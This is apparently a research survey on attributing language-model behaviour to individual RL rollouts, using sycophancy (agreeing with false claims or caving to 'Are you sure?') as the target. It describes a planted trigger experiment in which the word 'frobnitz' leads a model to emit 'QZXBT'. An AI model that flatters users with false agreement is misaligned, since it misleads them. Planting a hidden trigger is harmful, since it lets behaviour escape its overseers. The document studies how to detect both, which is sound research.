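The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege gives an example for a bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few actions and receives a reward. We can build another example with Rege's update rule, which divides each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. Suppose a policy agrees with probability 0.1, earns 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting, and has a step size of 0.2. If it agrees in the next round, its log-odds of agreement rise by 0.2/0.1 = 2.

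If we now remove an earlier rollout that had raised the log-odds by a tiny amount $\delta$, the next rollout in replay still agrees, but the policy gives it a slightly lower probability. Dividing by that probability makes the update larger, so the log-odds finish $0.8\delta$ higher than they did with the earlier rollout included. In recollection, the policy also agrees slightly less often, which exactly offsets the larger update, so the expected log-odds finish $\delta$ lower. PPO and GRPO do not divide by the probability in this way, so a reversal under either method would need a different cause.

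Rege also proves that replaying cannot, in general, determine the effect of removing a rollout under recollection. Even if we knew how the removal would change the outcome on every possible continuation, and how likely each continuation was in the original run, we would not know how the altered policy shifts those likelihoods.

Recorded data are enough when the learner affects later data only through known action probabilities and the original run had some chance of taking every action that the altered run might take. Single-turn training of a language model nearly meets these conditions if the prompts and the reward model stay fixed, since the developer can compute the probability of any response. The developer then reweights each recorded response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but these ratios become extreme for long responses. A 1 per cent rise in the probability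 of every token makes a 500-token response about 145 times as likely.

GRPO also makes it ambiguous what removing a rollout means within a single round. In the earlier group of four rollouts, one agrees and earns 3, while three corrections earn 1 each. If we delete the agreeing rollout and recompute the advantages, the other three have equal rewards and advantages of zero, so the prompt produces no update. If we only skip the agreeing rollout's own update, as in Rege's definition, the three corrections keep their advantage of −0.58 and the policy still learns to correct less.

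### Gradient similarity within one round

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided having to choose between replaying old rollouts and collecting new ones by studying one PPO round at a time. The rollouts are fixed within a round, so they could adapt TracIn and score each rollout by the dot product of its PPO gradient and the gradient of a target function. A positive score means that learning from the rollout raised the target function's value.

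They proposed two targets, here written for a language model with $n$ rollouts in the round:

$$f_{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad f_{\text{return}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The action target is the log-probability of one chosen response. The return target is a proxy for expected reward, and it rises when the policy makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. We hold the advantages $A_i$ fixed when differentiating.

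In practice, the method scores the same rollouts that it uses to compute the return target. At the start of a round, the PPO gradient for rollout $i$ is $g_i=A_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$, and the gradient of the return target is the average of these, $\bar g$. The score is $g_i^\top\bar g$, so a rollout counts as helpful if its update points in roughly the same direction as the average update of its round.

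As an example of sycophancy, suppose a policy with one parameter, $\theta$, agrees with a false claim with probability $p=\sigma(\theta)=0.1$. Agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the claim earns 0, and the advantage is the reward minus the mean reward of 0.1.

| Rollout | Share of rollouts | Advantage | Gradient of log-probability | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 10% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.81 |
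| Corrects | 90% | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.01 |

The average push is 0.09. Both kinds of rollout score as helpful under the return target, and both make the policy more sycophantic. A correcting rollout has this effect because it earns less than average, so the update makes correction less likely. In this example, correcting rollouts account for a share $p$ of the total push towards agreement, where $p$ is the probability that the policy agrees. That share is 10 per cent here, but it would be 50 per cent if the policy agreed half the time and 90 per cent if it agreed nine times in ten. An investigator who searched the rollouts only for sycophantic text would miss the correcting rollouts' contribution.

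Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used the action target to study how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the top-scoring records included both slowing down with a positive advantage and other actions with a negative one. Later, the top records came mostly from situations that resembled the target. Towards the end, the scores settled near zero and were mostly noise. If the same happens in language models, we will learn little from rollouts in the last rounds of a run about how the policy learned to agree.

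The lowest-scoring records under the return target had inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, a small game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, many of these advantages had the wrong sign compared with averages over repeated play. Looking for inaccurate advantages would not help if the reward model is biased toward agreement, because an agreeing rollout's advantage can then be accurate and still reinforce sycophancy.

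To test the scores, Hu and colleagues dropped records with negative scores under the return target and repeated the round from the same starting parameters. The agent's return usually rose, whereas dropping a similar number of records at random usually lowered it. They then filtered every round this way, which they call iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). Across six games and control tasks, IIF needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match standard PPO. Dropping all the records with negative scores often worked less well than dropping some of them, probably because the effect of dropping many records is not the sum of their separate effects.

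This is decent evidence that the scores identify records that hold back reward within a round. It doesn't test the action target, because Hu and colleagues inspected the top records for that target but did not remove them and retrain. They also acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because the scores do not track a record's effect on later data.

### Following a rollout into later rounds

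A single round can give the wrong impression of a rollout's value. In a lunar landing game, *RL-IF* reports samples that look harmful in their own round but improve the policy in the long run. To measure such effects, it defines RL-LOO, a leave-one-out quantity for reinforcement learning:

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z;f)=f\big(\tilde\theta_T^{-z}\big)-f(\theta_T)$$

Here $\tilde\theta_T^{-z}$ are the final parameters after we omit one occurrence of $z$ from one update and let the altered policy generate all later rollouts. This is the effect of removal under recollection, relative to the actual run.

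The estimator, also called RL-IF, follows a small shift in the parameters through the rest of training. Let $\Delta_{t,j}$ be the shift after update $j$ of round $t$, with $\Delta_{t,0}$ the shift at the start of the round, when the policy writes its rollouts. Removing $z$ creates an initial shift of $\frac{\eta}{m}\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\ell$ is the PPO loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $m$ the number of samples in the update. In every later round the shift follows

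$$\Delta_{t,j}=\mathbf A_{t,j}\,\Delta_{t,j-1}+\mathbf B_{t,j}\,\Delta_{t,0}$$

$$\mathbf A_{t,j}=I-\eta_t H_{t,j},\qquad \mathbf B_{t,j}=-\frac{\eta_t}{m}\sum_{u}\nabla\ell(u)\,\nabla\log P_t(u)^\top$$

The matrix $\mathbf A$ represents the optimisation effect and is the same factor that trajectory methods use in supervised training. Because $H_{t,j}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the recorded samples, $\mathbf A$ describes what happens to the shift if the data stay the same.

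The matrix $\mathbf B$ represents the sampling effect. The sum runs over the samples $u$ in the update, and $P_t(u)$ is the probability that the policy at the start of the round generates $u$. A shift $\Delta_{t,0}$ changes the log-probability of $u$ by about $\nabla\log P_t(u)^\top\Delta_{t,0}$. Samples that become more likely would appear more often, so their gradients get more weight, while the gradients of samples that become less likely get less. $\mathbf B$ is zero in the round from which we remove $z$, because that round's rollouts already exist.

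A rollout's score is $\nabla f(\theta_T)^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the shift in the parameters at the end of training. One backward pass through the run can score every sample, but it requires the parameters and data from every update. An investigator who has only the final policy's parameters cannot compute these scores, even if the rollouts were saved.

### The sampling effect in experiments

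To check the estimator, the researchers trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, to run. They took two consecutive rounds of PPO with a KL penalty, removed random subsets of 4,096 samples, and retrained 32 times for each of 100 subsets. The altered policies generated new rollouts each time. The linear datamodeling scores (LDS) for the return target were:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
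| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

The sampling effect added almost nothing, which goes against the usual account of why on-policy training is hard to attribute. Hu and colleagues, for instance, warned that ignoring a rollout's effect on later data could cause errors that compound exponentially over the rounds. The retrained policies did generate new data, so the test could have shown an advantage for the full estimator. The result suggests that over short stretches of training, an investigator may be able to ignore the sampling effect and save much of the computation.

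The result was different in FrozenLake, where the researchers removed single samples, let later rollouts change, and retrained 256 times to estimate the effects over two rounds. The full estimator had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.46 for the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The standard errors on the two lower figures are about 0.16, so the full estimator's advantage is uncertain. Still, FrozenLake's learning rate was 50 times that of the robot tasks and its loss curved far less steeply, and both differences should make the sampling effect relatively larger.

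*RL-IF* also includes a theorem that bounds how much the sampling effect can change the combined product of matrices. The bound grows slowly with the number of rounds, but the proof assumes that the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of rounds since the removal, so that it falls to half its first-round value in the second round and a third in the third. The theorem does not apply if the learning rate stays roughly constant.

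### How far the result reaches

The one-parameter policy shows what two rounds can miss. It agrees with probability $p=0.1$ and gets a reward of 1 when it agrees. Training subtracts the mean reward and takes steps of size 1. Each round adds $p(1-p)=0.09$ to $\theta$ on average over its rollouts. Suppose removing a rollout shifts $\theta$ by a tiny $\delta$.

If the later rollouts and their advantages stay fixed, the shift changes the pushes from agreeing and correcting rollouts by equal and opposite amounts, so the next round still adds 0.09 and the shift remains $\delta$. In the recursion, $\mathbf A=1$.

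If the shifted policy writes its own rollouts, the next round adds a slightly different amount. The derivative of $p(1-p)$ with respect to $\theta$ is

$$p(1-p)(1-2p)=0.09\times0.8=0.072$$

so $\mathbf B=0.072$ and the shift grows to $1.072\,\delta$. After ten rounds with the probability held at 0.1, it would be $1.072^{10}\approx 2$ times its original size. Half of the rollout's influence would then come from the sampling effect.

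The LDS would not have shown this. Over two rounds, the factor of 1.072 applies only once, and equally to every first-round rollout. The LDS depends only on how the scores rank the subsets, and multiplying every rollout's score by the same number doesn't change that ranking. The robots' identical scores are therefore compatible with a sampling effect that doubles every rollout's influence over ten rounds.

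In a real run, the probability would move away from 0.1 as the policy changed. If the steps are small, a policy with a slightly higher $\theta$ follows the same path a little earlier, so the gap between the two policies is proportional to their speed, $p(1-p)$. An early shift therefore grows by a factor of 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8, as agreement rises from 10 to 50 per cent, then shrinks back to its original size by the time agreement reaches 90 per cent.

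A smaller learning rate would spread this growth over more rounds without reducing it, because the sampling effect in this example depends on how far the policy has moved. When an investigator is looking into a large rise in sycophancy, the policy has already moved a long way.

If the learning rate shrank as the theorem requires and the probability were held at 0.1, a shift would grow by only 23 per cent in ten rounds and take about 9,000 rounds to double. But the policy would also learn very little after the first few rounds.

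The sampling effect can change the ranking of rollouts when they affect different behaviors. Suppose the policy has separate parameters for two types of prompt. During the run, agreement rises from 10 to 50 per cent on medical claims and from 50 to 90 per cent on historical claims, and both increases take the same number of rounds. An early shift in either parameter keeps its size if the data is fixed, but if the policy generates new data each round, the shift grows by a factor of 2.8 for medical claims and shrinks to 0.36 of its size for historical ones.

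The target here is the sum of the two log-odds. If one early rollout shifts the historical parameter by 5 units and another shifts the medical one by 1, the historical rollout ranks first when the data are fixed. With new data, the historical rollout's effect is 1.8 and the medical rollout's is 2.8, so an investigator who looked only at the optimisation effect would pick the wrong rollout.

The example exaggerates the sampling effect in one respect, because its loss has no curvature on fixed data to dampen a shift. Nobody seems to have measured whether a language model trained with reinforcement learning behaves more like the robots or FrozenLake. *RL-IF* does not determine when the sampling effect dominates.

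Estimates of the optimisation effect also have errors over long runs. The recursion assumes plain gradient descent, but the robot experiments used the Adam optimiser, and this kind of mismatch already makes estimates less accurate in supervised training. Deng and colleagues found that even with the right optimiser, the error grows with the learning rate and the number of later updates. A modest language-model run of 300 rounds with 32 updates each has 9,600 updates, but *RL-IF* scored a language model's rollouts over windows of at most two rounds, or 64 updates.

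### What the filters count as helpful

Most methods for scoring rollouts exist to make training faster or raise its reward. *RL-IF* uses its scores for a filter called RINSE, which runs PPO for a few rounds and scores the samples by the optimisation effect. It then returns to the start and retrains on the recorded samples, leaving out some of those with the most negative scores. Because the retraining reuses recorded samples, the improvement from RINSE does not show whether the scores predict what happens when the altered policy generates new data.

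The language-model experiment trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to continue text without toxicity. Each round collected 64 continuations of 30 tokens, with a hate-speech classifier as the reward model. Averaged over three seeds, RINSE reduced toxicity on new prompts more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. These toxicity figures are hard to interpret because they come from a second classifier, part of a toolkit for Danish, while the prompts were English Wikipedia comments. The reward during training also improved more under RINSE. There was no leave-one-out test on the language model, so nobody knows how well RINSE's scores match the effects of removing data there.

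Hu and colleagues had run a very similar experiment with IIF on the same model. IIF discarded about half the rollouts in each round and reached a higher reward than standard PPO in about a quarter of the time. The main lesson for an investigator is that computing a gradient for every rollout of a 2.7-billion-parameter model is practical. In their runs, this took about two seconds per round of 256 rollouts, compared with 86 seconds for a standard PPO update.

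In *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a training example's influence as how removing it would change the final training reward. Their method, RFT-Inf, approximates this by measuring how well the example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all training examples, much like the return target within one round. They judged the method by whether training reached a higher reward and converged faster. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) selects data for tasks whose answers a program can check, and reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 2.66 times fewer steps while using a tenth of the data in each stage.

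InfOES is the method closest to the investigator's setting. In *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested it on TinyLlama-1.1B and Alpaca-7B with PPO, GRPO and a related algorithm. They trained a reward model on several preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. In each round, the current policy answers eight validation prompts about helpfulness or harmlessness, and the advantages of these answers define a return target. InfOES then discards the 15 per cent of rollouts with the lowest scores. For Alpaca-7B with PPO, the average reward on test prompts rose from 3.65 to 3.83.

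Suppose the reward model favours agreement, as some preference models trained on HH-RLHF do. A sycophantic rollout gets a high reward and a positive advantage, so its update makes similar responses more likely. If the validation answers also earn more for agreeing, that update points towards a higher return and the rollout scores as helpful. InfOES would keep it and might discard a rollout that pushes the policy towards correcting the user. The test also measures reward, so it would count the result as an improvement. A filter for reward should behave this way, but the lowest-scoring rollouts are therefore the wrong place to look for causes of sycophancy.

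*Learning from the Right Rollouts* scores rollouts against human-preferred answers with worked reasoning, rather than against the reward. Its method, I-PPO, computes the gradient that would make those answers more likely, drops every rollout whose PPO gradient points the opposite way, and weights the rest in proportion to their scores. For Rho-1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 40 per cent with ordinary PPO to 46 per cent with I-PPO. Across five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO also improved performance on other mathematics datasets, physics problems and questions about everyday behavior.

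Random filtering did worse on Rho-1B, so the gain did not come just from using less data. As another check, GPT-4o sorted the rollouts that reached correct answers by the quality of their reasoning. Flawed reasoning, such as skipped steps or errors that cancelled out, was more common among rollouts with negative scores. But the researchers did not check the scores by removing individual rollouts and retraining.

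An investigator could adapt I-PPO by replacing the worked solutions with replies that correct false claims, or keep the one-round score and replace the return target with the agreement rate. Either change only requires a new target gradient. The rollouts whose updates raise inappropriate agreement would get the highest scores for sycophancy, whatever reward they received. Neither change was tested in these experiments, and a plausible ranking would be weak evidence, since gradient size, fluency and differences between seeds can all be mistaken for a signal, as Nautiyal found with a planted behavior.

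## Checking whether rollout scores follow the behaviour or something else

If a policy often agrees with false claims, any list of its rollouts will include some sycophantic ones, so a list of top-scoring rollouts can look convincing even if the scores are meaningless. To test the scores, we need a run in which we already know which rollouts taught the behavior. Nautiyal created such a run by planting a behavior during GRPO training, and released the experiment as BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing other attribution methods in the same way.

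### Planting a behavior with a known cause

The planted behavior is to write the invented word "QZXBT" when a prompt contains another invented word, "frobnitz". A language model would almost never write QZXBT unprompted, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already produces. Nautiyal therefore began with a supervised warm-up of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using ten examples for 200 steps. GRPO then ran for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per step in groups of four. During the first 200 of these steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus reward of 8, which they received if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find these boosted rollouts.

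Nautiyal trained three policies with the same settings but different seeds and tested each on 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz". The policies wrote QZXBT in response to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of the prompts.

To check whether the boosted rollouts cause the behavior, Nautiyal removed them and retrained, using a closely matched earlier setup in which the bonus lasted for the whole run. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 0.350, 0.150 and 0.300 on the three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random left the share unchanged each time. The smallest drop is only three prompts out of 20, but the share fell on all three seeds.

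On seed 0, the retrained policy still wrote QZXBT for about 65 per cent of the prompts, which Nautiyal attributes to the warm-up. This was a drop of 0.350, so the original policy had scored 100 per cent and random removal could not have raised its score.

### Gradient size works as well as a targeted score

Nautiyal first computed one gradient for each training step, compressed it to 65,536 numbers and compared it with the gradient for producing QZXBT, so all 16 rollouts in a step received the same score. The table shows precision, which is the fraction of the n top-scoring rollouts that were boosted, where n is the total number of boosted rollouts. GAS, which comes from *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), measures the angle between two gradients, regardless of their size.

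| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size, no target | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance, whole run | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Chance, early window only | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Ranking the steps by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, does better than all three targeted methods on two of the seeds. An investigator who saw only the targeted methods' results would probably trust them, because they do more than four times better than chance.

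The cause lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact update for a group of $G$ rollouts when $k$ of them earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0:

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the mean gradients of the log-probability over the higher-reward and lower-reward rollouts. In a group of four, the factor in front is 0.43 if one or three rollouts earn the higher reward, 0.50 if two do, and zero if all four rewards are equal. GRPO cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards, so the formula holds for any two reward values, and a bonus of 8 has the same effect as a bonus of 1.

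Nautiyal used no KL penalty, so a group with equal rewards contributed nothing to the gradient. The size of a step's gradient therefore depended largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards. The bonus created such groups during the first 200 steps, so large gradients were common then. The targeted methods seem to have distinguished steps that changed the policy from steps that barely changed it.

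The last row of the table supports this reading. It gives the share of boosted rollouts among those from the early steps that had a nonzero gradient. Picking rollouts at random from that window would have beaten every method on every seed. When Nautiyal applied the methods only within the window, all of them scored within about 0.03 of chance.

Part of this failure was unavoidable. Each step mixed boosted and ordinary rollouts that all shared one score, so even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58 over the whole run. The lottery also made the task harder. If half the rollouts were eligible for the bonus and 43 to 47 per cent received it, then roughly 86 to 94 per cent must have contained QZXBT. In many groups all four rollouts probably contained it, so the lottery alone determined which ones GRPO reinforced and which it discouraged, and this could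 not be predicted from their text.

### Fluency and unstable verdicts

Distinguishing rollouts within a step requires a separate gradient for each one. The training logs contained only hashes of the rollouts, not their text, so Nautiyal generated new responses from the policy at step 100. The test measured how often a response containing QZXBT scored higher than a response to the same prompt that lacked it. This is a within-group AUC, where chance is 0.5.

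On 882 such pairs from seed 2, GAS scored 0.669 after subtracting each group's average gradient and 0.652 without that step. Gradient size scored 0.721. The average log-probability per token, a simple measure of how fluent a response is under the policy, scored highest at 0.724. It also matched or beat every gradient method on the other two seeds.

By step 100, 82 to 93 per cent of responses contained QZXBT. Responses without it tended to have a low probability under the policy, so "contains QZXBT" and "fluent" had become nearly the same label. The seed with the lowest share of responses containing QZXBT also had the lowest AUC for fluency, as expected under this explanation.

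Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. The target was now the gradient of a sentence containing QZXBT minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word replacing QZXBT. The table shows the resulting AUCs with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) |
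| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Seed 1 alone would suggest that GAS works and gradient size does not, but seed 0 gives the opposite result. Nautiyal had decided in advance that GAS would count as successful only if it beat both chance and gradient size, with a reasonably narrow confidence interval. None of the seeds met that standard.

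The AUC for GAS changed even between batches of responses from the same policy. With a fresh batch from the seed 1 policy, it fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. Nautiyal calculated the confidence intervals by resampling groups within one batch, so they don't include the variation between batches or between training runs. Similarly, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that ordinary training can produce different models from the same dataset, so attribution should predict a distribution of outcomes.

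An AUC of 0.62 would be of limited use for picking out individual rollouts even if it were stable. The pretraining scores that Sindlinger and colleagues tested had a similar limit. Sentences with the right grammatical pattern usually scored higher on average, but sentences without it often ranked at the top.

### The signal in individual tokens

One result did hold on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient of only the QZXBT tokens in the response and measured its cosine similarity with two targets. One target used QZXBT where it occurs in the policy's own responses, and the other used a constructed reply that begins with QZXBT.

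| Target | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QZXBT where it occurs in real responses | +0.230 | +0.114 | +0.295 |
| QZXBT placed at the start of a reply | −0.027 | +0.002 | −0.111 |

A token's gradient depends on the model's activations at that position, which depend on the preceding text. Training the model to write QZXBT mid-sentence therefore requires different parameter changes than training it to open a reply with the word. On seed 2, the constructed target points the wrong way, so it would tend to rank the occurrences that reinforced the word among those that suppressed it.

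This model uses the same vector to read and write each token, which may make any two gradients for QZXBT more similar. That can't be the whole explanation, because the constructed target also contains QZXBT and does not align. Nautiyal treats the result as a lead and has not tested whether token-level scores can be used to find the boosted rollouts.

A whole response can hide such a signal. Suppose a response has 200 tokens whose gradients all have length 1. One token's gradient points exactly along the target and the rest point in unrelated directions. The sum has a length of about 14, so its cosine with the target is only 0.07. If ten tokens' gradients point along the target, the cosine rises to about 0.59. A stance that takes up a whole sentence could therefore show up more clearly in the sum than a single word, if its tokens push the parameters in similar directions.

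In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues found the same dilution in supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and searched for the documents that stated each fact. In one setting, a plain comparison of gradients found 1 per cent of the correct documents. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30 per cent.

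A change of loss function alone raised it to 35 per cent, and the two changes together found every document. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$ and the alternative is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

With the usual loss, a token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence has a gradient only a hundredth as large as with the alternative loss. A trained model is confident about the facts it has learned, so the usual loss gives little weight to the tokens that state them. On a second benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. When they used TRAK to rank the documents, accuracy fell by 8 per cent with the usual loss and by 40 per cent with the alternative. Restricting the other methods to the top ten tokens made little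 further difference on this benchmark.

The new loss is harder to justify for rollouts scored with the version of the policy that generated them. GRPO's update contains the factor $1-p$, so it has little effect on a token that the policy already generates 99 per cent of the time. Dropping the factor would credit the rollout with behaviour the policy had already learned. Selecting tokens avoids this problem, but the investigator first has to know which tokens matter.

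### From a marker word to sycophancy

Nautiyal uses the failures to draw up a list of controls for attribution in reinforcement learning. Several are easy to apply to QZXBT, because a text search finds every occurrence. Sycophancy has no such marker, so each control has to be adapted.

| Control | With QZXBT | With sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Rank by gradient size, with no target | Do the same, and also rank by response length |
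| Room for success | Calculate the best precision that the scores could reach | Do the same with graded labels; if every step has the same share of agreeing rollouts, one score per step cannot beat chance |
| Coverage | Check that the stored gradients include the parameters for QZXBT | Check on a sample of rollouts that stored and full gradients give similar results |
| Context | Take the target from QZXBT in real responses | Take it from the passages in real responses that endorse the false claim |
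| Fluency | Compare responses that the policy finds about equally probable | Do the same, at a checkpoint where the policy agrees on some attempts and corrects on others |
| Repetition | Use several seeds and several batches of responses | Do the same, and repeat the labeling with a second grader |

The coverage check comes from a mistake in an earlier version of the experiment, which stored only the first 65,536 parameters of the gradient. These covered the vectors for only about 43 tokens, and QZXBT was not among them, so the scores could not have detected it.

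The context control requires finding the passage that states the response's stance, and a language model can do much of this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to quote the words in each response that take a position on the user's claim. They got exact quotations for 6,678 of 6,960 responses and matched all of these to tokens in 23 models. An exact quotation can still be the wrong passage, so a person should check a sample. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also trimmed responses to the decisive part, then balanced the length of sycophantic and other conversations. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 of its automatic labels.

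The investigator can also look for places where the base and final policies differ. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two models' predictions were almost the same at 83 to 98 per cent of token positions, depending on the training method. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains in accuracy. Sycophancy may be spread across more tokens, and a large difference can also reflect a new way of opening answers, so the investigator still has to read the candidate passages that the comparison finds.

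In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) located decisive sentences more directly, by letting a model finish its reasoning 20 times from each point in a trace. A sentence counted as a strong sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 87 per cent of sycophantic traces had such an anchor, while 13 per cent of correct traces had a sentence that raised accuracy by as much. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a model that would usually answer correctly has little room to improve. Still, the results show that agreement can depend on a single sentence, at least in models that reason before answering.

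Choosing tokens by directions in the model's activations is riskier. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the tokens that most strongly activated its sycophancy directions resembled those that activated random directions, so anyone who uses this method should also run it with random directions.

A single target may not cover every form of sycophancy. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" affect answers through different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A target built from stated opinions could therefore miss rollouts that trained the policy to give in to pushback, much as the constructed target missed QZXBT.

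Gradient size also has to be interpreted differently when the reward comes from a learned reward model. Its scores are rarely exactly equal, so almost every group produces an update, and large gradients might come from prompts where the reward model scores one style only slightly higher than another. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from a recommendation task, in which a recommended item chosen by one of 40 people could receive the same advantage as an item chosen by all 40.

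Length can have a similar effect. *LearnAlign* (2025) reports that longer responses have smaller gradients when training averages over tokens, and that selecting data by plain gradient matching favored short responses. If the policy's agreeing responses are shorter than its corrections, a score that depends on gradient size will favor agreement because of length alone.

Fluency can bias the results in either direction. At the QZXBT checkpoint, the behavior was common and responses without it were improbable. Early in a sycophancy run, the agreeing responses may be the improbable ones, so a score that only tracks fluency would rank corrections higher. The ranking could then reverse during training even though the score's relation to sycophancy had not changed.

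The scores should also beat a simple rule. In the planted experiment, searching for QZXBT and checking each match's advantage nearly reproduces the list of boosted rollouts. For sycophancy, the investigator can label each rollout +1 if it agrees with a false claim and −1 if it corrects one, then multiply the label by the rollout's advantage. This rule needs no gradients and flags corrections that GRPO discouraged. Influence scores are worth computing only if they reveal something the rule misses, such as rollouts on unrelated topics that made the policy more agreeable.

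### How far the planted case carries over

Results may be better elsewhere, for several reasons. Nautiyal tested one model of 1.5 billion parameters, one algorithm and one invented word. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that shared tokens explain much of the influence in small models, while more abstract similarities matter in larger ones. Abstract similarity would help with sycophancy, which can be worded in many ways. The link between gradient size and unequal rewards comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it may not hold for PPO. The warm-up had also made the behavior so common by step 100 that few responses without QZXBT were left for comparison.

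The test of individual responses is also indirect. The responses were new, so the policy had never trained on them and they could not have affected its behavior. The test measures whether a gradient can distinguish text that contains the behavior from text that does not. A method could fail at this and still find influential rollouts in the original run, or succeed and miss them. GAS was also the only attribution method that Nautiyal tested on individual responses while controlling for fluency, and it does not account for a rollout's effect on later rounds. For a proper test, an investigator should save the text, reward and advantage of every rollout, along with regular checkpoints of the policy.

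In other respects, the planted case should have been easier to attribute than sycophancy. Nautiyal knew which rollouts had received the bonus and when, could label the behavior without error, and had shown in a similar setup that removing such rollouts weakened the behavior. If the scores are unreliable here, an investigator has little reason to trust them on a behavior with disputed labels and no known starting point.

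Sycophancy may also not come from a small set of examples. When *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used an attribution method to filter 60,000 preference pairs out of a DPO dataset, the trained model remained as sycophantic as before. An attribution method can only find a cause that is concentrated in particular examples, so Nautiyal concentrated the cause in a known set of rollouts.

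## When the cause is spread across the whole dataset

The 60,000 preference pairs whose removal made so little difference came from the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues found that most of the model's sycophancy appeared at this stage, but they could not find the pairs responsible.

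### A rise without sycophantic examples

Blank and colleagues counted a model as sycophantic when it answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then switched to a wrong answer after the user objected without naming another answer. They tested each model on 1,000 questions and 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 switched 12.5 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6 per cent after DPO and 33.0 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. An investigator who compared only the fine-tuned and final checkpoints might have attributed the rise to reinforcement learning, although almost all of it came from DPO.

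The size of the rise depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model switched 97.5 per cent of the time before DPO and 96.7 per cent after. A target function built from those conversations would have shown no increase to explain.

The DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model writes better responses. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone gave a rate of 38.1 per cent, and training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 alone gave 21.1 per cent.

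Very little in these pairs resembles the behavior. Only 4 per cent have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of those, and none of the 11 contains sycophantic agreement. A language model judge found agreement with the user's position in 5.9 per cent of preferred responses and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, that response was preferred only 10.6 per cent of the time.

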